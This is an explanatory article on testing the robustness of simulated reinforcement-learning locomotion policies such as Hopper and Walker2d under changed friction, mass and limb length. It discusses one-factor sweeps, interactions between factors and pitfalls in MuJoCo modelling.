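# Testing robust locomotion policies under changed physics: varying one parameter versus several

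## What does it mean for a locomotion policy to be robust to changed physics?

In reinforcement learning, an algorithm tries out actions, measures a numerical reward and adjusts a controller to collect more of it. In simulation, this can produce a controller that makes a legged body hop, walk or run. Such a controller is robust to changed physics if it keeps working without further training when the body or the ground differs from the one it learned on.

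Many controllers are not robust in this sense. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Shifting Dynamics During Deployment* (2021), Stanton, Fakoor and colleagues trained a one-legged figure called Hopper at one value of ground friction and then ran it at a lower one. High scores at the original friction did not carry over to the lower one, and the researchers described learned controllers in general as "quite brittle". The weakness was still present in 2026, when Chen, Hu and colleagues tested 20 algorithms under 220 altered conditions in *RobustRLlib*. Scores fell as the alterations grew, both for methods designed to be robust and for ordinary ones.

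### The bodies and their returns

The controller, usually called a policy, is here a neural network that maps an observation of the body to an action many times a second. MuJoCo, a physics simulator, then computes how the body moves. In Gymnasium's *Hopper*, the standard version of the task, the figure has a torso, a thigh, a leg and a foot, and the policy sets the torque at the three hinges between them. The policy receives eleven numbers: the height of the torso, the angles of the torso and joints, and the matching velocities. These don't include friction or mass, so a change in either affects the policy's input only by changing how the body moves.

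An episode is one attempt at the task and lasts at most 1,000 steps of 0.008 seconds, or eight seconds of simulated time. At every step Hopper earns one point for being upright plus its forward speed in metres per second, minus a very small penalty for large torques. The sum over the episode is the return. A Hopper that stood still for the whole episode would collect about 1,000, while one that collected 3,000 over the same time would have averaged roughly two metres per second. The episode stops early if the torso drops to a height of 0.7 or tilts by 0.2 radians, about eleven degrees. A Hopper that falls after two seconds loses three quarters of its time to earn points, so a small slip can greatly reduce the return.

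Three other bodies recur in this literature. Gymnasium's *Walker2D* (Walker2d in most papers) has two legs, seven parts and six hinges, and like Hopper it moves in a vertical plane. Gymnasium's *Half Cheetah* also moves in a vertical plane. It has nine parts, the policy drives six of its joints, and it is rewarded for running forward as fast as possible. Gymnasium's *Ant* has four legs and eight hinges, and it moves in three dimensions. It is 75 centimetres tall but weighs only 911 grams, including 327 grams for the torso.

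### The robust objective

Write x for the vector of physical parameters, for instance x = (ground friction, torso mass, thigh mass), and π for the policy. The quantity of interest is then

J(π, x) = the expected return of policy π in a simulator with parameters x.

The return is an expectation because Gymnasium adds a little noise to each body's starting position and because some policies choose their actions at random. A tester estimates J by averaging over episodes. Training is also random. The same algorithm run with a different training seed, the number that fixes its random draws, produces a different policy and so a different J. Claims about a training method therefore need several seeds. Stanton and colleagues used ten. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, 2026) used five and averaged 20 episodes for each.

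The nominal setting is the default values of the parameters, normally those used in training. These defaults can change between versions of the same environment. According to Gymnasium, the left foot in Walker2d had a friction of 1.9 and the right foot 0.9 up to version 4, and version 5 gives both feet 1.9. A policy trained in an earlier version therefore faces changed physics in version 5, even if nobody intended to test its robustness.

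The uncertainty set, X, is the set of parameter values over which the policy should perform well. Somebody has to choose it. Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *RRLS*, a benchmark suite for robust reinforcement learning, provide sets with one, two or three parameters for each body. The three-parameter sets are boxes with these sides (masses in kilograms):

| Body | Parameter | Range in the set | Nominal value |
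|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | ground friction | 0.1 to 3.0 | 1.00 |
| | torso mass | 0.1 to 3.0 | 3.53 |
| | thigh mass | 0.1 to 4.0 | 3.93 |
| Walker2d | ground friction | 0.1 to 4.0 | 0.7 |
| | torso mass | 0.1 to 5.0 | 3.53 |
| | thigh mass | 0.1 to 6.0 | 3.93 |
| HalfCheetah | ground friction | 0.1 to 4.0 | 0.4 |
| | torso mass | 0.1 to 7.0 | 6.36 |
| | back thigh mass | 0.1 to 3.0 | 1.53 |
| Ant | torso mass | 0.1 to 3.0 | 0.33 |
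| | front left leg mass | 0.01 to 3.0 | 0.04 |
| | front right leg mass | 0.01 to 3.0 | 0.06 |

Some of these ranges are very wide. The mass of Ant's front left leg goes up to 75 times its nominal value, which would make that leg weigh more than three times as much as the whole original Ant.

Given a set, the robust objective is

maximise over π the minimum over x in X of J(π, x).

Herremans and colleagues call the search for the worst x the inner problem and the search for the best policy the outer problem. The value of the inner minimum is the policy's worst-case return. In an invented example where X contains only three floors, one policy returns 3,000, 3,000 and 600, and a second returns 2,100, 2,000 and 1,900. The first has the higher average, 2,200 against 2,000, but the second ranks higher under the robust objective because its worst return is 1,900 rather than 600. The formula doesn't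 weight the members of X by likelihood, so the second would rank higher even if the floor where the first returns 600 hardly ever occurred. A policy is robust only relative to some X, and changing X can change the ranking.

### Fixed parameters and moving disturbances

In the opening case, friction stayed low throughout the episode, whereas a shove or a gust of wind comes and goes within one. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson, 2024) describes a model for each case. In the static model, the environment uses one x from the set for the whole episode. In the dynamic model, an adversary can pick a new x at every step in response to what the body is doing.

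The dynamic adversary is at least as harmful, because it can choose to leave x alone. A policy that secures some return against it therefore secures at least that much in the static case, but is often too cautious. The two models have the same solution if the policy reacts only to the current state, without memory, and the set is "rectangular", meaning that the adversary may choose the worst behaviour separately for each combination of state and action. Sets of masses and friction coefficients aren't rectangular, because a torso, for example, has the same mass in mid-air as on landing. A policy with memory can also do better in the static case, plausibly because it can learn about the floor from the first few hops, but finding the best such policy is NP-hard, which in practice means intractable for large problems.

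In an intermediate case, parameters drift by a limited amount within an episode. *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (2024) tests policies under this kind of drift and reports the scores separately from the static ones. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) likewise separates research on added disturbances from research on parameters that vary between episodes. Nearly all the mass and friction tests that this literature relies on are static, whatever model the training method assumed.

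### How training aims at robustness

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (RARL; Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) trains the policy in alternation with an adversary, a second network that applies forces to the body and whose reward is the negative of the policy's. On Hopper, the adversary applies a two-dimensional force to the foot. The rationale is that a wrong friction coefficient affects the body much like an extra force at the point of contact, so practice against forces should help a walker trained on carpet cope with ice. Mass and friction keep their nominal values during training.

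In **domain randomization**, the algorithm draws a new x before each episode, usually uniformly from the set, and the policy learns to maximise its average return over the draws. The policy trains with changed masses and floors, but because the method maximises the average return rather than the minimum, it would favour the one of the two invented policies above that fails on the third floor.

Two methods train a policy on changed parameters and optimise it against the worst ones. *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method* (2022) introduced M2TD3, which learns to predict return from the state, the action and the parameters. It shifts the parameters towards the values with the lowest predicted return and improves the policy there. The static-model method of Zouitine and colleagues works in rounds. Each round finds the parameters under which the current policy performs worst, solves an ordinary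 learning problem at those parameters, adds the solution to a list, and builds the next policy from the most pessimistic estimate on the list.

**Worst-case value updates.** Most algorithms keep an estimate V(s) of the future return from each state s, and update it from the reward r and the estimate for the next state s′. The robust version substitutes the least favourable of the transition laws p that lie close to the nominal one:

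V(s) = expected value of [ r + γ · min over p of E_p V(s′) ],

where γ, slightly below 1, discounts later rewards. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, measure closeness by a statistical divergence and carry out the minimum by giving low-valued next states exponentially more weight. In its pure form the update needs data from nominal physics only. Their full method adds a collection of simulators with varied parameters, so it belongs partly with the methods that train on changed bodies. Herremans and colleagues move the pessimism to run time: their policy trains normally, and a planner then corrects its actions by imagining slightly worse next states than a learned model predicts.

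Regularising a policy or constraining its network may make it more robust, and neither requires changing mass or friction in training. One common regulariser, standard in several algorithms, is a bonus for random actions. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021) proves that training with this bonus at nominal physics makes a policy robust to a set of similar dynamics. Other work limits how sharply the action may respond to the observation, usually with a Lipschitz bound, ‖π(o₁) − π(o₂)‖ ≤ L‖o₁ − o₂‖ for any two observations o₁ and o₂. *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) enforces such a bound by dividing each weight matrix by its largest singular value.

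A Lipschitz bound on a policy is only loosely linked to robustness under changed physics. According to *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026), earlier humanoid studies used such bounds mainly to stop the robot from shaking. Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026), in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, found that a smoother four-legged robot withstood sudden changes in its target velocity, which are not changes in physics. The bound limits how much the policy's response can vary for a given difference in observation, but it doesn't limit how much a slippery floor changes the observations. Nakanishi and colleagues make a related point with a traveller who can cross a valley by a short narrow bridge or a long wide one. In fog the wide bridge is the better choice, but taking smoother steps would not lead the traveller to choose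 it.

How to interpret a robustness test depends on whether the policy was trained with changed parameters. A policy trained with domain randomization that performs well at half the usual friction may have already encountered that friction in training. If a policy trained only at nominal physics performs equally well, it has generalised to friction it never encountered in training.

### Factors, levels and what a test can reach

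To test robustness, researchers first choose which physical parameters to change, called factors, and which values to give them, called levels. Papers often state levels as multiples of the nominal value. *GEM* (2026), for example, scales body masses at test time, with 1.0 as the nominal setting and all the learned networks frozen. Chen and colleagues use "factor" in the same sense and "magnitude" for the distance from nominal.

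Two tests that vary "mass" can change the robot in different ways. Stanton and colleagues multiply the mass of every body part by the same number, whereas Herremans and colleagues change only the torso's mass. A level of 1.5 therefore means a uniformly heavier Hopper in the first test and a top-heavy one in the second.

Testers also need to compare the parameter values in a test with the training range, which is the set of values used to train the policy. For an ordinary policy this range is a single point, while for domain randomization it can be a whole box, with an interval for each parameter. Testers may then choose values inside or outside the box.

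A policy is brittle if a modest change in physics causes a large loss of return or a fall. The field has no agreed threshold for "large" or "modest", but a failure shows brittleness only if the change is modest. A Hopper policy that falls when friction drops by a tenth is brittle, but at a tenth of nominal friction, perhaps no policy could hop at all. Including floors that slippery in the test set would then give every method the same low worst case.

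The robust objective covers every x in X, and a box with three continuous sides contains infinitely many, but a test can visit only a finite number of them. Sampling noise aside, the lowest return among the tested points can overestimate the true minimum over the set, possibly by a lot, but can never underestimate it. Kim and Sreenath raise the same problem for training on a finite collection of simulators, where the worst case may lie between the sampled ones and leave "blind spots". Because a fall cuts off the return so abruptly, a policy can do well at two neighbouring levels and still do badly between them.

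The chosen test points can all lie outside the set. Hopper's default torso mass is 3.53 kilograms, but the table's range for it stops at 3.0. A tester who varied only friction or only thigh mass, and left the torso at its default, would therefore test no points in the three-parameter set.

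## How is a one-factor sweep run, and what can it show?

In a one-factor sweep, a tester sets one physical parameter of the simulator to a series of values, leaves every other parameter at its default, and records the return a trained policy collects at each value. The result is a curve of return against the parameter, usually one for each training method.

### The procedure

The tester first trains several policies with the same algorithm, each from a different seed, then freezes their network weights for the test. The tester should also freeze any running averages the code uses to rescale observations, because updating them would let the policy adapt a little to the new physics.

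Next the tester chooses a factor and its levels, for instance 0.5, 0.6 and so on up to 1.5 times the nominal value. The list should include 1.0, so that the curve contains the policy's ordinary score. Write x⁰ for the vector of nominal values and c for a level. For factor i, the sweep estimates

R_i(c) = J(π, x⁰ with its i-th entry replaced by c · x_i⁰)

at every c on the list. All the curves for one policy meet at c = 1, where the physics is nominal whichever factor is under test. If they don't meet there, apart from sampling noise, the test code has changed something else.

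Each point on the curve is an average. In the Hopper tests by Herremans and colleagues, each point covers 100 episodes, 20 from each of five policies. Returns from the same policy are not independent evidence about the training method, so they first averaged the returns within each policy. They then drew a 95% bootstrap interval, which estimates the uncertainty of the mean by recomputing it many times from resampled data. This interval is rough because there are only five policies.

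Error bands mean different things in different papers. Pinto and colleagues plotted the standard deviation, which measures how widely single results scatter and doesn't shrink as the number of seeds grows. A confidence interval for the mean narrows with more seeds, and with 50 policies a 95% interval would reach only about 0.28 standard deviations to either side. Two standard-deviation bands can therefore overlap even when the means clearly differ.

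Some testers divide the curve by its value at c = 1 and call the result retention. If a policy's return is 3,000 at nominal mass and 2,400 at 0.7 times nominal mass, its retention at the lower mass is 0.8. Which method ranks higher can depend on whether testers compare raw returns or retention, as discussed later under scoring.

### The sweeps of 2017

Many later tests followed the design used to test RARL, a method that trains a policy against an adversary pushing on its body. Pinto and colleagues compared RARL with TRPO, an ordinary learning algorithm that RARL also uses internally. For each of five tasks, they trained 50 policies per method from different seeds, with networks of the same size. The tasks included the walking and hopping bodies, InvertedPendulum (a cart that balances a pole), and Swimmer (a chain of three links moving through a thick fluid).

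The table lists what they swept and how the best policy from each method scored at nominal physics, with one standard deviation.

| Task | Mass that they varied | Nominal mass | Friction sweep | Best TRPO policy | Best RARL policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | pendulum | 4.89 | no | 1,000 ± 0 | 1,000 ± 0 |
| HalfCheetah | torso | 6.36 | yes | 5,093 ± 44 | 5,444 ± 97 |
| Hopper | torso | 3.53 | yes | 3,614 ± 2 | 3,590 ± 7 |
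| Walker2d | torso | 3.53 | yes | 5,418 ± 87 | 5,854 ± 159 |
| Swimmer | none | not applicable | no | 358 ± 2.4 | 354 ± 1.5 |

At nominal physics, the best TRPO policy was slightly ahead on Hopper and Swimmer. But RARL had the higher average over all 50 policies on both tasks, and also on HalfCheetah and Walker2d. Its results on Hopper also varied much less between runs, so part of its advantage there came from having fewer bad training runs.

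The RARL and TRPO policies were both trained with the standard masses and friction. In both the mass and friction sweeps, the RARL policies kept more of their return than the TRPO policies as the parameter moved away from its training value. The TRPO policies lost much of their return in the friction sweeps. At the training values, the best RARL policies already scored 7 percent higher than the best TRPO policies on HalfCheetah and 8 percent higher on Walker2d, so their higher curves on those two bodies are partly due to a higher starting point. Hopper gives a cleaner comparison because the best policies of the two methods started within one percent of each other.

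Pinto and colleagues also froze each policy and trained a new adversary against it. RARL did better here too, which is less surprising because its policies had trained against similar forces. The mass and friction sweeps are more informative because neither method's training included those changes. The adversary's learned forces suggest why training against it might also help on slippery floors. While Hopper's foot was on the ground, the adversary pushed against gravity, which takes weight off the foot and reduces its grip.

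They left Swimmer out of the sweeps because changes in mass or friction hardly affected its policy. That is a reasonable choice for comparing methods, since a task where no policy loses performance can't show which method is more robust. But a Swimmer policy trained with either method would have looked robust because of the task, so a level curve isn't necessarily due to the training method.

In the 2017 study that included the one-factor sweeps later papers copied, Pinto and colleagues also varied torso mass and friction together for Hopper and HalfCheetah. They displayed the returns as heatmaps, with one cell for each combination. RARL collected much more return than TRPO in most cells, though not all.

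### Inherited factors

In June 2026, Herremans and colleagues tested Hopper by changing torso mass and ground friction. They explained that they took both factors from Pinto and colleagues to avoid cherry-picking. A simulator has dozens of adjustable parameters, and researchers can make a weak method look robust by trying many of them and publishing only the two most favorable curves. Using factors that Pinto and colleagues had chosen nine years earlier rules this out.

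On Hopper, the pessimistic planner reduced the loss of return in the separate sweeps of torso mass and friction, and when both factors changed at once. The tests on Reacher, a robot arm, varied joint damping and motor gear ratio instead, with the same result.

They also ran the planner without its pessimism to find out where the gain came from. Planning alone helped considerably on Reacher, but on Hopper the pessimism was often the only thing that helped. If the sweep had compared only the original policy and the full method, the whole gain would have seemed to come from pessimism on both bodies.

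Even when the factors are borrowed, other choices can favour a method. Herremans and colleagues tuned their planner by hand. They enlarged the assumed disturbance until performance at nominal physics collapsed, tightened a limit on how far the planner relies on its learned model of the body, and repeated both steps until robustness stopped improving. This required measuring robustness during tuning. If they measured it in the same altered environments used for the final curves, those curves somewhat overstate the planner's robustness.

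A sweep in simulation also leaves out the time the planner takes to compute each action. With a lookahead of 20 steps on a fast graphics card, the planner needed 0.09 seconds per action, while Hopper's policy has to act every 0.008 seconds. The simulation pauses until the action is ready, but a real robot would fall during the delay.

### Sweeping limb lengths

*ADARL* (Li, Leng and colleagues, 2025) changed the shape of the body. The method is based on the idea that a policy network with more capacity than the task needs will fit incidental details of the physics it trained on. It limits capacity through the rank of the network's weight matrices, roughly the number of independent directions a layer can pass information in. Training starts with a high rank. At long intervals, the algorithm decomposes each matrix into components of decreasing strength and keeps the strongest, up to 98 percent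 of the total strength. If the rank is too low, the policy can't represent what it needs to, but if it is too high, the policy becomes sensitive to noise in the dynamics. Li and colleagues prove a bound that shows this trade-off for a linear model, and rely on experiments for neural networks.

Hopper and Walker2d changed shape from one training episode to the next. For Hopper, the lengths in episode number i were

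torso = 0.4 + 0.2 · sin(0.2 i)  and  foot = 0.39 + 0.2 · sin(0.2 i).

The torso ranged from 0.2 to 0.6 and the foot from 0.19 to 0.59. Walker2d's torso ranged from 0.1 to 0.3 and its foot from 0.05 to 0.15, again on a shared sine wave.

After training, Li and colleagues ran four sweeps. For each body, they varied the torso length with the foot length fixed, and then the foot length with the torso length fixed. They reported the results in four plots, without a table of levels and returns, and wrote in summary that AdaRL outperformed its strongest competitor "in the majority of cases". There were evidently exceptions, but the summary doesn't identify them or give their size.

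The training schedule makes these sweeps more demanding than they look. Torso and foot length followed the same sine wave, so Hopper's foot was always 0.01 shorter than its torso, and Walker2d's foot was always half as long as its torso. The policies never trained on a long torso with a medium foot, for example. Each foot length was paired with only one torso length in training, so a sweep that fixes the foot and varies the torso tests a new combination at nearly every point, even when each length appeared in training.

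The competitor in the sweeps came from Tiwari, Gottesman and Konidaris (2025), in *Geometry of Neural Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces*. They proved that, under certain conditions, the states a policy can reach during training lie on a surface whose dimension depends on the number of actions rather than the number of state variables. They used this to design a network layer that learns sparse representations, with the aim of better control of bodies with many joints. It isn't a robust training method, and Li and colleagues themselves class it as non-robust. Their comparison did include RNAC, which optimises against unfavourable dynamics, and Parseval regularisation, which keeps weight matrices close to orthogonal. Both scored lower in the main results:

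| Body, at nominal physics | AdaRL | Tiwari and colleagues | RNAC | Parseval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,110 ± 323 | 1,850 ± 235 | 1,542 ± 63 | 1,411 ± 457 |
| Walker2d | 3,992 ± 567 | 3,281 ± 179 | 1,907 ± 621 | 2,368 ± 1,347 |

These scores come from fixed nominal dynamics, so they measure how well a policy performs on the standard body after training on varying ones. The strongest competitor was therefore chosen by nominal return. A method with a lower nominal score might have lost less as the limbs changed length, and the four sweeps don't show whether RNAC or Parseval did. AdaRL also started the sweeps with a lead of about 260 points on Hopper and 710 on Walker2d. If its return changed by the same amount as the competitor's at every limb length, it would still win most cases without being any less sensitive to limb length. The evidence shows only that AdaRL usually collected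 more return than one good non-robust method when one length changed.

### Four sweeps on one walker

Kim and Sreenath described their design more completely in April 2026. They tested mainly on Walker2d and varied mass, inertia (resistance to rotation), friction and motor torque strength. Each factor ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 times its nominal value in steps of 0.1 while the others stayed at 1.0. That makes 11 levels per factor and 41 different settings in total, since the four curves share their nominal point. They ran five seeds at every setting and plotted mean returns with 95% confidence intervals. The plots shade 0.8 to 1.2 as the training range, so five levels of each factor lie inside it and six outside.

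Kim and Sreenath's method, RAPO, combines worst-case value updates with extra training weight on the simulators in which the policy currently does worst. They compared it with PPO, a standard algorithm without robustness measures; PPO with domain randomization; RARL; and EPOpt, which trains on the worst fraction of episodes from a range of simulators.

Inside the shaded band, RAPO and PPO scored about the same. A change of up to 20 percent in one factor was apparently too small to reveal a difference between a robust method and an ordinary one on this body. Beyond the band, PPO's return collapsed. Domain randomization slowed the decline but didn't prevent it, RARL's results were unstable, and EPOpt's cautious policy earned a lower return. RAPO declined only modestly, even at 0.5 and 1.5. A sweep ending at 1.2 would have suggested that the robust method made little difference.

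At the extremes, RAPO lost the most return when both of its components were removed, and less when only one was. The ranking of RAPO, domain randomization and plain PPO was the same on Ant, HalfCheetah and Hopper. Hopper was the most sensitive to changed physics, while the methods performed more similarly on Ant. RAPO's advantage requires extra computation because each update uses several simulators, though all methods had the same budget of simulated experience.

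Interpolating or extrapolating from a few levels can be misleading. In the inertia sweep, RAPO did better at 0.5 than at 0.6, although 0.5 is further from nominal. Kim and Sreenath attribute this to the extra weight given to difficult simulators in training. A tester who had tried only 0.5 and 1.0 would have missed the lower return at 0.6. Returns also fell towards the edges of the training range, so a level inside that range isn't necessarily easy.

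The friction curves were flat from 1.0 upwards on all four bodies. Kim and Sreenath explain that the frictional force didn't differ there, and basic mechanics supports them. A friction coefficient μ sets an upper limit on the sideways force between foot and floor:

|sideways force| ≤ μ · (force pressing the foot down).

A foot that already grips needs less friction than the limit allows, so raising the limit doesn't change how the body moves. The policies therefore faced almost the same problem at all six settings in the upper half of the friction sweep. Steady performance across those settings is no evidence that a policy could cope with different motion, for the same reason that Swimmer's insensitivity to mass was no evidence in 2017.

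### When one edit changes several things

A one-factor sweep can attribute a drop in performance to that factor only if the edit changes nothing else. MuJoCo describes a robot as a set of bodies, which move, and geoms, the shapes attached to them. Changing one number can alter several physical properties of these parts, or fewer than the tester intended.

Lengthening a limb also makes it heavier if its density and thickness stay the same. According to URLab's *Geometry & Collision*, a guide to a tool that connects MuJoCo with the Unreal game engine, a geom's mass is its density times its volume. Rotational inertia increases even more than mass. A thin uniform rod of mass m and length L has inertia mL²/12 about its centre, so at constant density and thickness its inertia grows with the cube of its length. Stretching Hopper's torso from 0.4 to 0.6, the midpoint and top of AdaRL's training range,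 would multiply its mass by about 1.5 and its inertia by about 3.4. If the robot falls over with the longer torso, the added weight may be the cause.

The effect of lengthening the torso depends on how the model file specifies mass. In Debian's *MjGeom.cs*, a file from MuJoCo's plugin for the Unity game engine, geoms have a default density of 1,000 (that of water in kilograms per cubic metre), but setting a mass overrides it. With a fixed mass, a torso 1.5 times its nominal length would weigh the same, but its inertia would grow by a factor of 2.25. Two laboratories could therefore report the same torso length but have tested bodies with different masses and inertias.

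Lengthening a shape doesn't necessarily move the joint at its end. According to MuJoCo's *XML Reference*, each body's position is set relative to its parent body, so a tester who stretches a thigh must also move the lower leg, or the two will overlap. Moving these parts can also change the torso's height relative to the limit at which the task ends an episode. A shorter Hopper may then lose return because it starts closer to that limit.

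**Mass and inertia.** A tester can change mass or inertia by editing the model file and letting MuJoCo recompute everything, or by loading the model and overwriting values in its compiled form. According to MuJoCo's programming guide, most MuJoCo functions treat the compiled model as fixed. In that form, mass and inertia are stored separately, so changing one doesn't change the other. A user of the Brax simulator reported on GitHub that changing both isn't enough, because at least five other stored quantities depend on them, including the combined mass of each part and everything attached to it. The user suspected that the software doesn't update these automatically. By contrast, *MJBody*, a software module for bodies whose mass changes during a simulation, rescales inertia along with mass.

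Raising only a part's mass is like placing a lead weight at its exact centre, which makes it heavier but no harder to turn. Raising its mass and inertia by the same factor is like building it from denser material. Kim and Sreenath deliberately treat mass and inertia as separate factors, so their mass curve covers only the first case. A walker made of material 1.5 times as dense would have both factors at 1.5, a setting that appears on neither the mass curve nor the inertia curve.

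When a robot's foot touches the floor, MuJoCo has to combine the friction coefficients of the two surfaces. Each geom has three coefficients, for sliding, twisting and rolling, according to URLab's guide. A GitHub feature request for another simulator, Genesis, says that MuJoCo uses the friction of the geom with the higher priority setting, or the larger value of each coefficient if the priorities are equal. The person who made the request had changed a robot's friction with little effect because the ground's friction was already high.

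The same masking can happen in reverse on Walker2d. In version 5 of Gymnasium's environment, both feet have a friction of 1.9, while the floor's nominal value is 0.7. If the feet and floor have equal priority, the contact friction is 1.9 for every floor value up to 1.9. Sweeping only the floor from 0.5 to 1.5 times nominal covers 0.35 to 1.05, so every level would produce the same contact friction, and the curve would be flat for any policy, however brittle. Kim and Sreenath's curves were flat only at and above nominal friction, which fits a foot that already grips. Masking by the feet would have flattened the curves below nominal as well.

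Testers can catch most of these problems before running any policy by reading the total mass, inertia and combined contact friction back from the simulator at the lowest and highest levels. They can then report these values next to each level.

### Reading a drop and reading a flat curve

If the return at some level falls below the nominal return by more than the variation between seeds and episodes, the parameter change caused the drop, because nothing else differed from the nominal runs. If the change was also modest, the policy is brittle at that setting. Later tests cannot overturn this result, because any uncertainty set that contains the setting has a worst-case return at least as low as the one measured there, apart from sampling noise.

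A drop in performance during a one-factor sweep also indicates where to look for a remedy, which is harder to tell when several factors change at once. Kim and Sreenath changed three together in a test of a quadrotor carrying a load on a cable. They raised the load to 0.5 kilograms, beyond the training limit of 0.25, lengthened the cable from at most 0.5 metres to 1.0, and doubled the range of random forces and torques. PPO crashed in 40 percent of the episodes and RAPO in none. This is strong evidence that PPO wasn't robust to the new conditions, but it doesn't show whether the load, the cable or the disturbances caused the crashes. Three separate sweeps could at least have shown whether any one of these changes was enough to cause them.

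A sweep can show that an edit caused a failure, but finding the physical mechanism may take another test. If Hopper falls when its torso is lengthened, which also makes it heavier, a tester can repeat the sweep with the torso's mass held constant. If Hopper no longer falls, the added mass was the cause; otherwise, the cause was the added length or the inertia that comes with it.

Flat curves need more checking because a curve can be flat even if the policy isn't robust. The task may be insensitive to the factor, as with Swimmer, or the edit may not have affected the contact between foot and floor. To check, the tester can run an ordinary policy through the same sweep as a control. If only the ordinary policy loses return, the changes were severe enough to matter. If neither policy loses return, the tester has learned little about how they differ and should try wider levels or another factor.

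Even a flat curve that passes this check describes performance along only one line in the parameter space. Kim and Sreenath's 41 settings for Walker2d lie on four such lines, each of which varies one factor and keeps the other three nominal. None of the settings combines a heavy walker with weak motors or a slippery floor, and the performance loss from such a combination can exceed the sum of the separate losses.

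Kim and Sreenath claimed more than their one-factor sweeps can show. They plotted their policy's predicted value during training, with one panel per factor and the other factors held at 1.0. The low values at the extremes rose over time, and they concluded that RAPO "actively covers entire parameter space". But the panels cover only four lines through that space, and the values are a network's predictions after one simulated step, not returns from complete episodes.

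## Why can one-factor sweeps mislead?

A friction sweep and a mass sweep each change only one parameter, so neither tests how a policy will do with a heavy body on a slippery floor. To predict that from the two sweeps, a tester has to assume some rule for combining the performance losses. The simplest rule is to add them, but the sweeps can't show whether that rule is correct.

### Splitting a joint result into parts

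Take one trained policy and write R(f, m) for its expected return when friction is f times nominal and mass is m times nominal. The nominal return is then R(1, 1), and every joint result splits into four parts:

R(f, m) = R(1, 1) + E(f) + E(m) + I(f, m).

E(f) = R(f, 1) − R(1, 1) is the effect of friction alone, and E(m) = R(1, m) − R(1, 1) is the effect of mass alone. I(f, m) is the interaction, meaning whatever remains. Putting the definitions together gives

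I(f, m) = R(f, m) − R(f, 1) − R(1, m) + R(1, 1).

Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti, in *Interactions and computer experiments*, apply the same idea to simulators in general. They call a response additive if the effect of changing several inputs together always equals the sum of the effects of changing each alone, and treat any departure as an interaction.

The scores in this table are invented:

| Setting | Score |
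|---|---|
| nominal | 100 |
| low friction alone | 85 |
| high mass alone | 80 |
| both, if the losses add up (100 − 15 − 20) | 65 |
| both, as observed | 20 |

The interaction is 20 − 65 = −45. A tester who had run only the sweeps would have seen nothing worse than 80.

Setting m = 1 in the formula for I makes the terms cancel in pairs, so I(f, 1) = 0 for every f. Likewise, I(1, m) = 0 for every m. The interaction is therefore zero at every point of both sweeps for any policy, however badly it does when both factors change. Adding levels or training seeds would make the estimates of 85 and 80 more precise but provide no information about the 20. Another policy could have the same two curves and score 65 or even 95 in the joint setting.

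The number of possible interactions grows quickly with the number of factors. With one changed level each, Kim and Sreenath's four factors have six pairwise interactions, four three-way interactions and one that involves all four. Borgonovo and colleagues also describe interactions that appear only in certain contexts. In one of their examples, the effects of two inputs add up until a fourth input passes 0.5, when a term containing their product appears. Similarly, changes to a walker's mass and friction could combine harmlessly at full motor strength but not with weak motors. A joint test of mass and friction at nominal motor strength would miss this.

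The size of an interaction also depends on the scale used for the score. Adding the invented policy's losses gives a predicted score of 65, while multiplying the fractions it retains gives 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, or a score of 68. A policy that scored 68 would have an interaction of +3 in points and none in logarithms. Statisticians call an interaction removable if some rescaling of the output, such as taking logarithms, eliminates it. The observed score of 20 is far below both predictions, so the forecast would have been wrong on either scale.

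### How walking can produce interactions

Basic mechanics suggests several ways that a policy could handle each of two changes alone but fail when they are combined. The numbers in the examples below are invented, and a policy that reacts to its observations may compensate for some of the effects.

Two changes that a motor can handle separately may together require more than its maximum torque. Suppose the knee needs 70 percent of that maximum at the hardest moment of each step. If the body is 1.3 times as heavy, the knee needs 91 percent. If the motors instead have 0.75 of their nominal strength, it needs 93 percent of their reduced maximum. With both changes, it needs 0.70 × 1.3 / 0.75, or 121 percent, and the leg buckles, although separate sweeps of mass and motor strength would have shown little or no loss at these levels.

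Extra weight high on a robot's body can make it slip by changing how it moves. The robot may lean further before the policy corrects it, then push off at a shallower angle, which takes more friction. If the heavier robot moved exactly as before, its feet would need the same friction coefficient, because the sideways and downward forces on them would grow in the same proportion. Suppose the usual gait needs a coefficient of 0.5 and the top-heavy gait needs 0.65. Neither gait slips on a floor with a coefficient of 1.0, but the top-heavy one alone slips on a floor with 0.6.

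A hopper that leaves the ground at upward speed v and lands at the same height spends 2v/g seconds in the air, where g is the acceleration of gravity. If extra mass reduces the take-off speed by a tenth, the flight also shortens by a tenth, say from 0.30 to 0.27 seconds. The leg has to swing forward during the flight. If the swing normally takes 0.25 seconds, the heavier hopper still has time to place its foot well. A slip at take-off might leave the leg further behind and lengthen the swing to 0.28 seconds, which fits into the normal 0.30-second flight but not the shortened 0.27-second one.

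Interactions can appear in the return even when the physical disturbances add up exactly. If two changes each use up 60 percent of the margin within which a policy can recover its balance, together they use up 120 percent. The policy may get nearly its full return under either change alone but fall within two seconds under both, and a Hopper that falls that early loses most of its return.

Borgonovo and colleagues show that a function that follows different formulas in different regions can have interactions even if each formula is a plain sum. No rescaling of the output removes these interactions. A walker's return is similar, with one pattern for episodes that run to the end and another for those cut short by a fall. When starting positions are random, some episodes near the boundary between these two regions end in a fall and others don't. The average return therefore drops over a narrow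 band of settings rather than at a single point, but it still isn't additive.

### Changes that offset each other

Interactions can also be positive, in which case the sweeps understate a policy's robustness. If we multiply every mass, inertia, motor torque and joint resistance in a walker by 1.4, all the forces grow in proportion to the masses, so the accelerations stay the same. The foot presses down 1.4 times as hard, which raises the friction limit by the same factor. The walker therefore moves as it did at nominal physics, and the policy collects its nominal return.

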